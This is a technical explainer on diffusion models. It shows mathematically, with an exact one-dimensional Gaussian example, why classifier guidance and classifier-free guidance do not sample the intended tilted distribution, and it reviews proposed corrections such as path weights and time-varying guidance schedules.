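# Why classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance do not sample the intended tilted distribution

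## Diffusion sampling, guidance and the distribution it was meant to produce

A diffusion model turns random noise into a sample, most often an image, by removing the noise in many small steps. Guidance changes those steps to push the sample towards a condition, such as the class "corgi" or a text prompt. In classifier guidance, the push comes from a separate image classifier. In classifier-free guidance, it comes from the difference between two outputs of the diffusion model itself. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) state in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that almost all modern text-to-image models use classifier-free guidance. Lu's (2026) textbook on generative models covers both methods as standard material.

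In general, neither method samples the data distribution reweighted by the probability of the condition raised to a power, which is the usual account of what their strength setting does. Bradley and Nakkiran disproved this account by counterexample, and *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proved it wrong for two families of mixtures. Both results hold even for models that make no errors.

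### Noising and the score

Write $p(x)$ for the distribution of the data. Noising shrinks a clean sample $x_0$ and adds Gaussian noise to it, a little at a time. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, wrote the process in continuous time. Its variance-preserving form is

$$dx = -\tfrac12\beta_t\,x\,dt + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,dw,$$

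where $\beta_t$ sets the speed and $dw$ is an increment of Brownian motion. After time $t$ the result is simply

$$x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t\,\varepsilon,\qquad a_t^2+b_t^2=1,$$

with $\varepsilon$ a standard Gaussian and $a_t$ falling from 1 towards 0. (Data with variance 1 keep variance 1 throughout, hence the name.) The density of $x_t$ is $p_t$. At a late enough time $T$, $p_T$ is close to a standard Gaussian whatever the data looked like, so drawing a starting point for the reverse journey is trivial.

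The score at noise level $t$ is the gradient $\nabla_x\log p_t(x)$, which points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the score is $-(x-m)/v$, which points towards the mean and grows in magnitude with distance from it. Multiplying a density by a constant only adds a constant to its logarithm and leaves the gradient unchanged. The score can therefore be computed from an unnormalised density, which accounts for much of the appeal of guidance.

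Nobody knows $p_t$ for photographs, so a network has to estimate its score. The network is trained with a squared-error loss to predict the noise $\varepsilon$ in each noised sample $x_t$. The prediction that minimizes this loss is the average noise given $x_t$, which equals $-b_t\nabla_x\log p_t(x_t)$. Dividing the predicted noise by $-b_t$ therefore gives an estimate of the score, and researchers use noise predictors and score estimators interchangeably.

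### Two samplers and the Langevin step

The reverse of a diffusion process is again a diffusion process, a result that Song and colleagues took from Anderson's work of 1982. For the variance-preserving process it reads

$$dx = \left(-\tfrac12\beta_t\,x-\beta_t\nabla_x\log p_t(x)\right)dt+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,d\bar w,$$

with time running backwards, so that $dt$ is negative. This is the stochastic sampler, and DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models) is a discretised version of it. Song and colleagues also derived an ordinary differential equation with no noise term and half the score:

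$$dx = \left(-\tfrac12\beta_t\,x-\tfrac12\beta_t\nabla_x\log p_t(x)\right)dt.$$

This is the deterministic sampler, which DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models) discretises. Single trajectories of the two samplers look quite different, but a large population of samples has density $p_t$ at every time $t$ under either equation, so both end at the data distribution.

A Langevin step explains why they agree. For a density $\rho$ and a small step size $h$, the step is

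$$x \leftarrow x+\tfrac{h}{2}\nabla_x\log\rho(x)+\sqrt{h}\,\eta,$$

with $\eta$ a fresh standard Gaussian. The score term pulls samples together and the noise spreads them out. If the samples already follow $\rho$, the two effects cancel in the limit of small $h$, and the population stays as it is. Starting from some other distribution, repeated steps converge to $\rho$ under mild conditions, though often very slowly. When Song and colleagues tried to generate small images with Langevin steps alone, the results were much worse than those of the reverse equations at the same computing cost.

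Subtracting the deterministic equation from the stochastic one leaves $-\tfrac12\beta_t\nabla_x\log p_t(x)\,dt+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,d\bar w$, which is a Langevin step for $p_t$ with step size $\beta_t|dt|$. So the stochastic sampler is the deterministic sampler with Langevin steps mixed in continuously, a standard fact that Bradley and Nakkiran restate. The Langevin steps don't change the distribution of the samples because they use the score of the samples' current density. With guidance, they generally use a different score.

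In practice, diffusion samplers take finite steps, which introduces discretization error. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) notes that many samplers trade accuracy for speed. The error occurs with or without guidance and shrinks as the number of steps grows. The equations here assume steps small enough to ignore it.

### From Bayes' rule to guidance

Suppose one wants samples that satisfy a condition $c$: a class, a prompt, or a measurement such as a blurred copy of the image. The right distribution is $p(x|c)$. Noising it gives densities $p_t(x|c)$, and either sampler will work if it follows their scores. Bayes' rule at noise level $t$ is $p_t(x|c)=p_t(x)\,p_t(c|x)/p(c)$. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes $p(c)$, which does not depend on $x$, and leaves

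$$\nabla_x\log p_t(x|c)=\nabla_x\log p_t(x)+\nabla_x\log p_t(c|x).$$

The last term needs some care. The likelihood $p(c|x)$ is the probability of the condition given a clean sample. The likelihood at noise level $t$ is an average of it over all the clean samples that could lie behind the noisy one:

$$p_t(c|x)=\int p(c|x_0)\,p(x_0|x_t=x)\,dx_0.$$

For class labels, one can learn this quantity directly. Song and colleagues trained a classifier on noised images. The training data are easy to make by adding noise to labelled images and keeping their labels.

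*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) applied this to large image models and named it classifier guidance. Each unguided step of the stochastic sampler draws the next sample from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Conditioning multiplies that Gaussian by the classifier's probability for the class. When steps are small, the Gaussian is so narrow that the log-probability is nearly linear across it, with gradient $g$. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function only moves its mean, here by $\Sigma g$, so the guided sampler draws from a Gaussian with mean $\mu+\Sigma g$ and the same covariance. The deterministic sampler has no Gaussian to shift, so Dhariwal and Nichol added the classifier gradient to the score instead.

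They then multiplied the gradient by a factor $s$, because the unscaled gradient had failed. With $s=1$ on a model trained without labels, their classifier gave the desired class a probability of around 50% for the finished images, but the images did not look like that class. Larger factors raised the probability to nearly 100% and produced recognisable images. Scaling cannot have caused the failure at $s=1$, because that factor leaves the gradient unchanged. With an exact score and an exact classifier, the samples would have followed $p(x|c)$, so errors in the two networks are the likely cause.

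Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, wanted to drop the classifier because it has to be trained on noised images, which rules out most existing classifiers. They also worried that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, a search for small changes that fool a classifier, and that this might explain why guided images did well on quality metrics that themselves rely on a classifier. They instead train one network to learn both the conditional and unconditional scores by randomly removing the condition during training, 10% or 20% of the time in their better runs. The sampler evaluates the network twice per step and extrapolates from the unconditional output past the conditional one.

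With exact scores this is the same rule as classifier guidance. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives $\nabla_x\log p_t(c|x)=\nabla_x\log p_t(x|c)-\nabla_x\log p_t(x)$: the difference of the two scores is the gradient that a perfect classifier would supply. Put it in place of the classifier, with strength $\gamma$, and

$$\nabla_x\log p_t(x)+\gamma\,\nabla_x\log p_t(c|x)\;=\;\gamma\,\nabla_x\log p_t(x|c)+(1-\gamma)\,\nabla_x\log p_t(x).$$

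Either side is the guided score. The left side is what classifier guidance computes and the right side what classifier-free guidance computes.

### The tilted distribution

At zero noise the guided score is exactly the score of

$$p_\gamma(x|c)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(c|x)^\gamma\;\propto\;p(x|c)^\gamma\,p(x)^{1-\gamma}.$$

This is the tilted distribution, which guidance is meant to sample. At $\gamma=0$ it is the data distribution, and at $\gamma=1$ it is the ordinary conditional distribution. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, it concentrates on the samples with the highest likelihood of the condition. For example, if three pictures are equally common in the data and have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being a corgi, their shares of the samples are 60%, 33% and 7% at $\gamma=1$, and 85%, 15% and about 0.1% at $\gamma=3$.

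The tilt is meant to trade variety for better individual samples, which other generative models can already do. One can sample at low temperature, which means raising the density to a power above 1 so that its peaks gain weight. In generative adversarial networks, the main rival of diffusion models at the time, one can narrow the range of the random input. Diffusion models lacked such a control. Dhariwal and Nichol tried scaling up the score and scaling down the injected noise, but got blurred, smooth images. Guidance worked better. Even in theory, it differs from low-temperature sampling, because the power applies only to the likelihood of the condition and leaves $p(x)$ unchanged. In the second form of the target, the unconditional density has a negative exponent when $\gamma>1$, so the tilt favours samples that are common within the class and rare outside it.

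Papers parametrise guidance strength in different ways. Here $\gamma$, Bradley and Nakkiran's symbol, always means the total power on the likelihood $p(c|x)$. A conditional model already includes one power of the likelihood, so guiding it with weight $w$ gives $\gamma = 1+w$, because $p(x|c)\,p(c|x)^w\propto p(x)\,p(c|x)^{1+w}$.

| Work | Symbol | What it multiplies | Value of γ |
|---|---|---|---|
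| Dhariwal and Nichol | s | classifier gradient, on an unconditional model | s |
| Dhariwal and Nichol | s | classifier gradient, on a conditional model | 1 + s |
| Ho and Salimans | w | extra guidance, on a conditional model | 1 + w |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | w | extra guidance, on a conditional model | 1 + w |
| Bradley and Nakkiran | γ | conditional score in the guided score | γ |

Time also runs in different directions. In the equations above $t$ grows with the noise, whereas Chidambaram and colleagues count from noise to data.

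### What the founding papers claimed

Dhariwal and Nichol observed that multiplying the gradient of $\log p(c|x)$ by $s$ gives the gradient of $\log p(c|x)^s$, since the normalizing constant drops out of the gradient. From this they concluded that the procedure is "still theoretically grounded in a re-normalized classifier distribution" proportional to $p(c|x)^s$. The identity is correct at any one noise level, but they gave no argument for the further claim that a sampler passing through all the levels ends at the tilted distribution.

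Ho and Salimans were more cautious, writing that guidance results in "approximate samples". The density they gave is for noised data and equals the conditional density times a power of the classifier's probability at the same noise level. They did not estimate how good the approximation is. They illustrated the target density with three Gaussian classes in the plane. As the guidance strength increases, the guided density of each class loses its Gaussian shape, moves away from the other classes and shrinks into a smaller region. They made this illustration by computing and normalising the density, so it shows the intended distribution but does not test whether the sampler produces it.

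They also saw that the equivalence with classifier guidance is guaranteed only for exact scores. A network's output is an unconstrained vector field that need not be the gradient of any function, so the difference between two such outputs is generally not the gradient of any classifier's log-probability. They pointed out that Dhariwal and Nichol got their best images by guiding a conditional model, even though guiding a conditional model with strength $w$ would be equivalent to guiding an unconditional one with strength $1+w$ if the networks were exact.

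### Three separate questions

Guidance is correct when $\gamma=1$ and its terms are exact. The guided score then equals the conditional score, so both samplers reverse the noising of $p(x|c)$ and end at $p(x|c)$. Guidance can go wrong in three ways, which the literature does not always distinguish.

- The strength differs from 1 while every network is perfect. A correct sampler would need the score of the tilted distribution after noising. The guided score is the score of something else, because, as Chidambaram and colleagues stress, noising and tilting do not commute.
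- The likelihood at each noise level is an approximation. This matters most for measurements, where $p(c|x)$ has a simple formula for clean images but its average over possible clean images does not. Song and colleagues already allowed for heuristic estimates in such cases. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) evaluates the likelihood at a single point, the denoised estimate of the clean sample. Suppose a noisy value of 0 could have come from $-1$ or $+1$ with equal chance, and the condition is that the clean value has size 1. The true likelihood is 1. At the denoised estimate, which is 0, it is zero. An error of this kind is present at $\gamma=1$ too.
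- The networks are imperfect. Even without guidance, the two samplers then stop agreeing, which is why *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) treats the stochastic and deterministic equations built from one learned score as two separate models. Guidance can magnify the errors: at $\gamma=5$ the guided score contains five times the error of the conditional estimate minus four times the error of the unconditional one.

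When a trained image generator runs at $\gamma=5$, both the power and network error affect its images, and the two effects can't be separated by looking at the images alone. Isolating the effect of the power requires data simple enough that the exact scores can be written down.

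## Why adding noise and tilting cannot be swapped

Sampling correctly requires tilting the data distribution before adding noise, but guidance adds noise first and then tilts separately at each noise level. The proof that the order matters does not rely on specially chosen data and assumes perfect networks, so the error comes only from the power used in the tilt.

### Averaging a power and raising an average to a power

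Write $L$ for the clean-sample likelihood $p(c|x_0)$. Tilting multiplies $p(x_0)$ by $L^\gamma$. Noising the result and applying Bayes' rule gives

$$\int p(x_0)\,L^\gamma\,p(x_t|x_0)\,dx_0 \;=\; p_t(x_t)\int L^\gamma\,p(x_0|x_t)\,dx_0 \;=\; p_t(x_t)\,\mathbb E[L^\gamma\,|\,x_t].$$

Up to a constant, this is the tilted-then-noised density. Guidance uses the likelihood at noise level $t$, which is $\mathbb E[L\,|\,x_t]$, and raises it to the power $\gamma$ afterwards. The guided score is therefore the score of the noised-then-tilted density

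$$p_t(x_t)\,\big(\mathbb E[L\,|\,x_t]\big)^\gamma .$$

For $\gamma>1$ the function $L^\gamma$ is convex, and Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. So $\mathbb E[L^\gamma|x_t]\ge(\mathbb E[L|x_t])^\gamma$, with equality only if $L$ is the same for every clean sample compatible with $x_t$. (For $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 the inequality points the other way.)

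Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to have come from either of two pictures, whose probabilities of being a corgi are 0.9 and 0.1. At $\gamma=3$ the correct factor is $(0.729+0.001)/2=0.365$. Guidance averages the probabilities before cubing, so it uses $0.5^3=0.125$.

The ratio of the two factors varies with $x_t$, because it depends on the probability that $x_t$ is a noisy version of the better picture. A constant ratio would do no harm, since constant factors don't affect the score. The last column below gives the ratio of the resulting forces, which is the gradient of the log of the factor that guidance uses divided by the gradient of the log of the correct one.

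| Chance of the better picture | Correct factor | Factor in guidance | Ratio of factors | Guided push ÷ correct push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0083 | 0.0013 | 6.6 | 0.25 |
| 6% | 0.045 | 0.0032 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 0.183 | 0.027 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.365 | 0.125 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 0.656 | 0.551 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

So guidance pushes too weakly when the better picture is very unlikely and too strongly almost everywhere else. The mismatch is even clearer when classes never overlap. In that case $L$ is either 0 or 1, so $L^\gamma=L$ and the correct density doesn't depend on $\gamma$, but the guided score still grows with $\gamma$.

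The two scores agree in three situations:

- At $\gamma=1$ both factors are $\mathbb E[L|x_t]$. (At $\gamma=0$ both are 1.)
- Without noise, $x_t$ determines the clean sample, so there is nothing to average over.
- At full noise, $x_t$ carries no information about the clean sample. The two factors are then different constants, and both densities are the same Gaussian after normalisation.

A guided sampler thus starts from the right distribution and has the right score at the very end. Its score is wrong in between.

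*Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) made this point early for products of two diffusion models. Adding the models' scores gives the score of the product of the two noised densities, but reverse sampling requires the score of the noised product. The paper treats guidance as a product of the data density and the likelihood. In a two-dimensional test, ordinary reverse sampling gave samples with an average log-likelihood of −6.47 under the intended product. A model with more steps reached −2.92. Langevin steps at each noise level reached 1.79 with the same amount of computation as the longer run, so a shortage of steps explains only part of the failure. Bradley and Nakkiran wrote in 2024 that the flaw was known in theory but ignored by practitioners and in much of the literature.

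### The right score at the last step

Du and colleagues noted that their composed densities still lead smoothly from Gaussian noise to the intended product. In guidance, the noised-then-tilted densities likewise start at a Gaussian and end at the tilted distribution. One can therefore object that the intermediate scores don't matter as long as the final one is correct. If the samples had these densities at every noise level, their final distribution would be the target.

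However, following the score of a density does not ensure that the samples have that density. At a fixed noise level, Langevin steps would bring them there eventually, but a diffusion sampler spends only an instant at each level. Whether its samples keep up is a question about how the densities change with time, which the Fokker–Planck equation answers. This equation gives the rate of change of a population's density when every member follows the same stochastic equation. For the noising process in $d$ dimensions, dividing it by the density gives

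$$\partial_t\log p_t=\tfrac12\beta_t\Big(d+x\cdot\nabla\log p_t+\Delta\log p_t+\|\nabla\log p_t\|^2\Big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the sum of the second derivatives. The conditional density $p_t(x|c)$ satisfies the same equation.

Now let $r_t=p_t(x|c)^\gamma\,p_t(x)^{1-\gamma}$, which is the noised-then-tilted density up to a constant. Its logarithm is $\gamma$ times one log-density plus $1-\gamma$ times the other, so its rate of change is the same combination of the two equations. The first three terms combine into the corresponding terms for $r_t$. The squared term does not, because for any two vectors $a$ and $b$

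$$\gamma\|a\|^2+(1-\gamma)\|b\|^2=\|\gamma a+(1-\gamma)b\|^2-\gamma(\gamma-1)\|a-b\|^2 .$$

Write $D_t=\nabla\log p_t(x|c)-\nabla\log p_t(x)$ for the difference of the conditional and unconditional scores. Then

$$\partial_t\log r_t=\tfrac12\beta_t\Big(d+x\cdot\nabla\log r_t+\Delta\log r_t+\|\nabla\log r_t\|^2\Big)-\tfrac12\beta_t\,\gamma(\gamma-1)\,\|D_t\|^2 .$$

Without the last term, $r_t$ would change exactly as a noised density does. Suppose the samples have density $r_t$ at some moment. Both guided samplers, the stochastic and the deterministic, then reverse the terms in the large bracket and nothing else. To stay on course in reverse time, the density would also have to grow at the rate

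$$\tfrac12\beta_t\,\gamma(\gamma-1)\Big(\|D_t(x)\|^2-\mathbb E_{r_t}\|D_t\|^2\Big),$$

where the average keeps the total probability at 1. For $\gamma>1$, this means that the population should multiply wherever the two scores disagree more than average and thin out elsewhere. A guided sampler only moves samples around and never multiplies or removes them.

The remedy is to give each trajectory a path weight whose logarithm accumulates at the rate $\tfrac12\beta_t\gamma(\gamma-1)\|D_t\|^2$. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, derived this weight from the Feynman–Kac equation, which is the Fokker–Planck equation with a growth term. They write the rate as $\tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\beta(\beta-1)$ times the squared score difference, which agrees with the rate above because their $\beta$ is the guidance strength $\gamma$ and their $\sigma_t^2$ is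 $\beta_t$ here. They conclude that the usual method does not sample the prescribed densities, including the final one, "except in special cases", and propose resampling trajectories according to their weights.

Suppose the two pictures in the example make up the whole dataset. At a given noise level, $\|D_t\|$ is then largest where the better picture has exactly a 25% chance, and it falls to zero where either picture is certain. The trajectories that should get extra weight are therefore the ones where it stays uncertain for a long time which picture will result, and guidance produces too few of them.

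### What the two samplers produce instead

The path weight also shows what guidance samples in place of the target. For the stochastic sampler, one can use Girsanov's theorem, which compares the probability of a single trajectory under two stochastic equations with different drifts. Relative to the unguided sampler, guidance changes the probability of a trajectory that ends at $x_0$ by a factor proportional to

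$$L(x_0)^\gamma\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\gamma(\gamma-1)\int_0^T\beta_t\,\|D_t(x_t)\|^2\,dt\Big).$$

The first part is the intended tilt and the second is the reciprocal of the path weight. Read backwards, the trajectories of the unguided sampler are ordinary noising trajectories. Averaging over them gives the output density

$$p_{\text{stochastic}}(x_0)\;\propto\;p(x_0)\,L(x_0)^\gamma\;\mathbb E\Big[\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\gamma(\gamma-1)\int_0^T\beta_t\,\|D_t(x_t)\|^2\,dt\Big)\,\Big|\,x_0\Big],$$

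where the expectation runs over all the ways of noising $x_0$. So stochastic guidance with $\gamma>1$ samples the tilted distribution multiplied by a penalty. The penalty falls hardest on clean samples whose noisy versions pass through regions where the scores disagree. The output is correct only if the average penalty is the same for every clean sample that the target allows.

When the same comparison starts from a given $x_t$, the weight that a guided trajectory accumulates from there to the end averages exactly $\mathbb E[L^\gamma|x_t]\,/\,(\mathbb E[L|x_t])^\gamma$, the ratio of the two sides of Jensen's inequality. This average is 2.9 in the 50% row of the table.

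Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, solved the deterministic case. They follow the sampler's density and $r_t$ along the same trajectory. The ratio of the two changes only through the extra growth term, so one can integrate it from the noisy end, where the densities coincide. They stop at a small noise level $t_0$, because scores can become infinite as the noise vanishes. Their result is

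$$p_{\text{deterministic}}(x)\;\propto\;p_{t_0}(x|c)^\gamma\,p_{t_0}(x)^{1-\gamma}\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\gamma(\gamma-1)\int_{t_0}^{T}\beta_s\,\|D_s(X_s)\|^2\,ds\Big),$$

where $X_s$ is the guided trajectory that ends at $x$. The penalty has the same form as before, but here it comes from a single guided trajectory and not from an average over noising trajectories. With guidance, the two samplers therefore have no reason to agree, even when the scores are exact.

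The formula is exact, but it does not give the density explicitly. Evaluating it at one point requires running the sampler's equation from that point back up to pure noise, and the normalising constant remains unknown. Closed forms exist for a few models. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a conditional distribution made of two Gaussians in one dimension and an unconditional distribution modelled as a single Gaussian. The unconditional model is deliberately cruder because real networks produce poor unconditional samples.

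### Guidance strength that varies with time

Jiang and Ma also treat a strength $\gamma(s)$ that changes during sampling. Let $\ell_s=\log p_s(x|c)-\log p_s(x)$, so that $\nabla\ell_s=D_s$. If the conditional and unconditional densities coincide at full noise, then

$$p_{\text{deterministic}}(x)\propto p_{t_0}(x|c)\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\int_{t_0}^{T}\beta_s\,(\gamma(s)-1)\big(\Delta\ell_s+\nabla\ell_s\cdot\nabla\log p_s(\cdot|c)\big)(X_s)\,ds\Big).$$

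This version starts from the ordinary conditional distribution and puts the whole effect of guidance in the exponential. For constant strength, it equals the earlier formula. Doubling the factor $\gamma-1$ doesn't simply double the exponent, because the trajectory $X_s$ also depends on the strength.

They checked both formulas on ten points spaced evenly around a circle, where the scores are known exactly. The condition is twice as likely at four neighbouring points as at the other six. With 200,000 samples from a 50-step deterministic sampler, the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the observed and predicted shares of the points was 0.5% to 2.1%. Sampling noise would account for only about 0.3%, and the coarse steps may explain much of the rest.

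The circle also shows how far guided samples can be from the tilted distribution. The four favoured points have the same likelihood, so the tilted distribution gives them equal shares at every $\gamma$. At $\gamma=9$, each should receive just under 25% of the samples. With constant guidance at that strength, the two outer points nearly disappeared, and the rarest of the four points received only about a tenth as many samples as the most common. A time-varying strength raised this ratio to 0.81.

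For image generators, Jiang and Ma propose the schedule

$$\gamma(t)=1+C\,(\bar\gamma-1)\,\frac{a_t\,b_t^2}{\beta_t},$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the nominal strength and $C$ keeps the time average of $\gamma(t)$ equal to $\bar\gamma$. Each of the three factors has its own purpose. Dividing by $\beta_t$ is meant to even out the contributions of different times, because $\beta_t$ rises from 0.1 to 20 in their setting and gives the noisiest times a coefficient 200 times larger. The factor $a_t$ favours times at which some of the clean image is visible, and $b_t^2$ reduces guidance near the end, where errors in the network's noise prediction turn into large errors in the score.

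The size of $\beta_t$ depends on how one measures time, which weakens the argument for dividing by it. Faster noising raises $\beta_t$ and shortens the time spent at each noise level by the same factor. With exact scores and small steps, constant guidance therefore gives the same output whatever $\beta_t$ is. Dividing by $\beta_t$ is a choice to guide less at high noise and more at low noise. That may well be a good choice, but none of the three factors comes from requiring the output to match the tilted distribution. Jiang and Ma list as a limitation that their schedule ignores how the score difference varies across space.

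The schedule was tested on three versions of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion with captions from MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. One measure was the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares feature statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. On Stable Diffusion XL with 8 sampling steps, the schedule had an FID of 75.0 at the extreme strength $\bar\gamma=23$, against 105.4 for constant guidance. At $\bar\gamma=7$ its FID was worse, 76.8 against 72.9, though its images were slightly more varied.

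Much of the advantage at high strength also seems to come from using few steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 at $\bar\gamma=23$, the schedule's lead fell from 7.8 FID points to 2.8 as the number of steps rose from 8 to 32. On version 2.1 it fell from 3.5 points to 0.2. The theory assumes infinitely small steps, so a gain that fades as the steps get smaller is poor evidence for it. The circle is a better test of the formula than the image results, which are better treated as evidence about a practical heuristic.

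### When guidance would be exact

Even with perfect networks, a guidance strength $\gamma$ other than 0 or 1 gives the right score at every noise level only if the ratio $\mathbb E[L^\gamma|x_t]/(\mathbb E[L|x_t])^\gamma$ does not depend on $x_t$. The extra growth rate is then zero everywhere, so $\|D_t\|$ must be the same at every point in space.

One way to satisfy this, which Jiang and Ma mention, is for the score difference to be constant in space. For example, if the conditional distribution is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance 1, and the unconditional distribution is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then the tilted distribution is Gaussian with mean $\gamma m$ and variance 1. Adding noise changes its mean to $\gamma a_t m$, and the guided score is exactly the score of this noised distribution.

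But these two Gaussians cannot be a class and the population that contains it, because $p(c|x) = p(c)\,p(x|c)/p(x)$ can't exceed 1 for a class, whereas the ratio of these two densities grows without limit. For any class or prompt, the guided score at other strengths is right at all noise levels only if the gradient of $\log p_t(c|x)$ has the same length everywhere in space. A smooth function with this property is linear, and a linear function that never exceeds zero is constant. Since $\log p_t(c|x)$ never exceeds zero, it must be constant in $x$, which means the condition carries no information about the sample.

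A sampler can end at the right distribution even if it follows the wrong scores. If only one picture in the data can satisfy the condition, the tilted distribution contains only that picture for every positive $\gamma$, and stochastic guidance with exact scores will produce it. Symmetry can have a similar effect when several pictures satisfy the condition and all receive the same penalty.

*REPA-G* (Sereyjol-Garros, Kirby and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that steers images towards the features of a reference picture. Its target multiplies the data density by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ measures the similarity of the features and $\lambda$ is the strength. The correct guidance term is the gradient of $\log\mathbb E[e^{\lambda V}|x_t]$, but the method follows the gradient of $\lambda\,\mathbb E[V|x_t]$. To equate the two, the paper assumes that training has reached a global optimum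 and that the gap in Jensen's inequality vanishes.

Taken literally, the second assumption requires $V$ to be the same for the whole dataset, in which case guidance would have no effect. This is because every clean sample is compatible with $x_t$ at full noise, so the gap can vanish there only if $V$ is constant. A weaker assumption would be enough, namely that the gap is constant in $x_t$ at each noise level, as it is for Gaussian data when $V$ is linear. Sereyjol-Garros and colleagues offer the assumptions as supplementary support and acknowledge that classifier guidance does not in general sample the tilted distribution exactly.

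## A Gaussian case solved exactly, and why two standard samplers disagree

The formulas for the output of guidance contain an average over trajectories or an integral along one, which nobody can evaluate by hand for most data. Gaussian data are an exception because when the conditional and unconditional distributions are both Gaussian, every score is linear in $x$ and the output of either sampler is Gaussian, so we only need to track its mean and variance. Bradley and Nakkiran's first counterexample uses such data in one dimension with exact scores, so only the guidance strength can cause an error.

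### The guided score in the Gaussian example

The condition $c$ is a number with distribution $N(0,1)$, and the data given $c$ follow $N(c,1)$. The two variances add, so the unconditional distribution is $N(0,2)$. Suppose one asks for $c=0$. The conditional distribution is then $N(0,1)$, and the tilted distribution is

$$p(x|c)^\gamma\,p(x)^{1-\gamma}\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\gamma x^2}{2}-\frac{(1-\gamma)x^2}{4}\Big)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\gamma+1)\,x^2}{4}\Big),$$

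a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $2/(\gamma+1)$.

Bradley and Nakkiran solve the example for a noising process that doesn't shrink the sample, $x_t=x_0+\sqrt t\,\varepsilon$. This simplifies the algebra and changes nothing essential, because dividing the variance-preserving $x_t$ by $a_t$ gives the same process with $t=b_t^2/a_t^2$. In the samplers, the $-\tfrac12\beta_t x$ term disappears and $\beta_t$ becomes 1.

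After noising, the conditional density is $N(0,1+t)$ and the unconditional density is $N(0,2+t)$. Their scores are $-x/(1+t)$ and $-x/(2+t)$, so the guided score is

$$-x\left(\frac{\gamma}{1+t}+\frac{1-\gamma}{2+t}\right)=-x\,\frac{1+t+\gamma}{(1+t)(2+t)}.$$

A correct sampler would follow the score of the tilted-then-noised density. That density is Gaussian with variance $2/(\gamma+1)+t$, and its score is $-x$ divided by this variance. Both scores pull samples towards 0, and the guided pull divided by the correct one is

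$$1+\frac{\gamma(\gamma-1)}{\gamma+1}\cdot\frac{t}{(1+t)(2+t)}.$$

For $\gamma>1$ the guided pull is too strong at every noise level except the two ends, where the ratio is 1. The excess peaks at $t=\sqrt2$, where it is 26% for $\gamma=3$ and 98% for $\gamma=7.5$.

### Solving both samplers

The deterministic sampler follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{x}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1+t}+\frac{1-\gamma}{2+t}\right).$$

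Dividing by $x$ turns the left side into the derivative of $\log x$. Integrating between the starting time $T$ and $t$ gives

$$x_t=x_T\sqrt{\frac{(1+t)^\gamma(2+t)^{1-\gamma}}{(1+T)^\gamma(2+T)^{1-\gamma}}}.$$

The sampler thus multiplies every starting value by the same factor. At $t=0$ the numerator is $2^{1-\gamma}$, and for large $T$ the denominator is close to $T$. The starting values have variance $T$, so the output has variance $2^{1-\gamma}$.

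For the stochastic sampler, it is easiest to follow the variance $V(t)$ of the population. Write $m(t)=(1+t)^\gamma(2+t)^{1-\gamma}$, so that the bracket in the guided score equals $m'/m$. The pull changes the variance at the rate $2(m'/m)V$, and the fresh noise adds one unit of variance per unit of time as $t$ falls:

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=2\,\frac{m'}{m}\,V-1,\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\!\left(\frac{V}{m^2}\right)=-\frac1{m^2}.$$

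Now integrate from 0 to $T$ and let $T$ grow. The starting variance drops out, because $V(T)/m(T)^2$ shrinks like $1/T$. Substituting $u=(1+t)/(2+t)$ leaves an elementary integral:

$$V(0)=m(0)^2\int_0^\infty\frac{dt}{m(t)^2}=2^{2-2\gamma}\int_{1/2}^{1}u^{-2\gamma}\,du=\frac{2-2^{2-2\gamma}}{2\gamma-1}.$$

Bradley and Nakkiran get the same variance by solving the stochastic equation for $x$ itself. They also ran both samplers with exact scores over a range of strengths, and the sample variances agreed with the formulas.

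| γ | Target variance, 2/(γ+1) | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.388 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.235 | 0.143 | 0.011 |

At $\gamma=7.5$ the deterministic sampler's output has less than a quarter of the intended standard deviation. Both samplers' outputs are too narrow because they omit a path weight that would give more weight to trajectories far from 0, where the score difference, $-x/((1+t)(2+t))$, is larger in magnitude. For $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 the outputs are slightly too wide. At $\gamma=0.5$ the target variance is 1.33, and the samplers give 1.39 and 1.41.

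For large $\gamma$, the target variance falls like $2/\gamma$, the stochastic sampler's like $1/\gamma$, and the deterministic sampler's exponentially. The stochastic sampler's variance therefore approaches half the target's. In their 2024 text, Bradley and Nakkiran write "about twice" instead of half, which must be a slip, since it contradicts their formulas and their remark that both outputs are sharper than the target.

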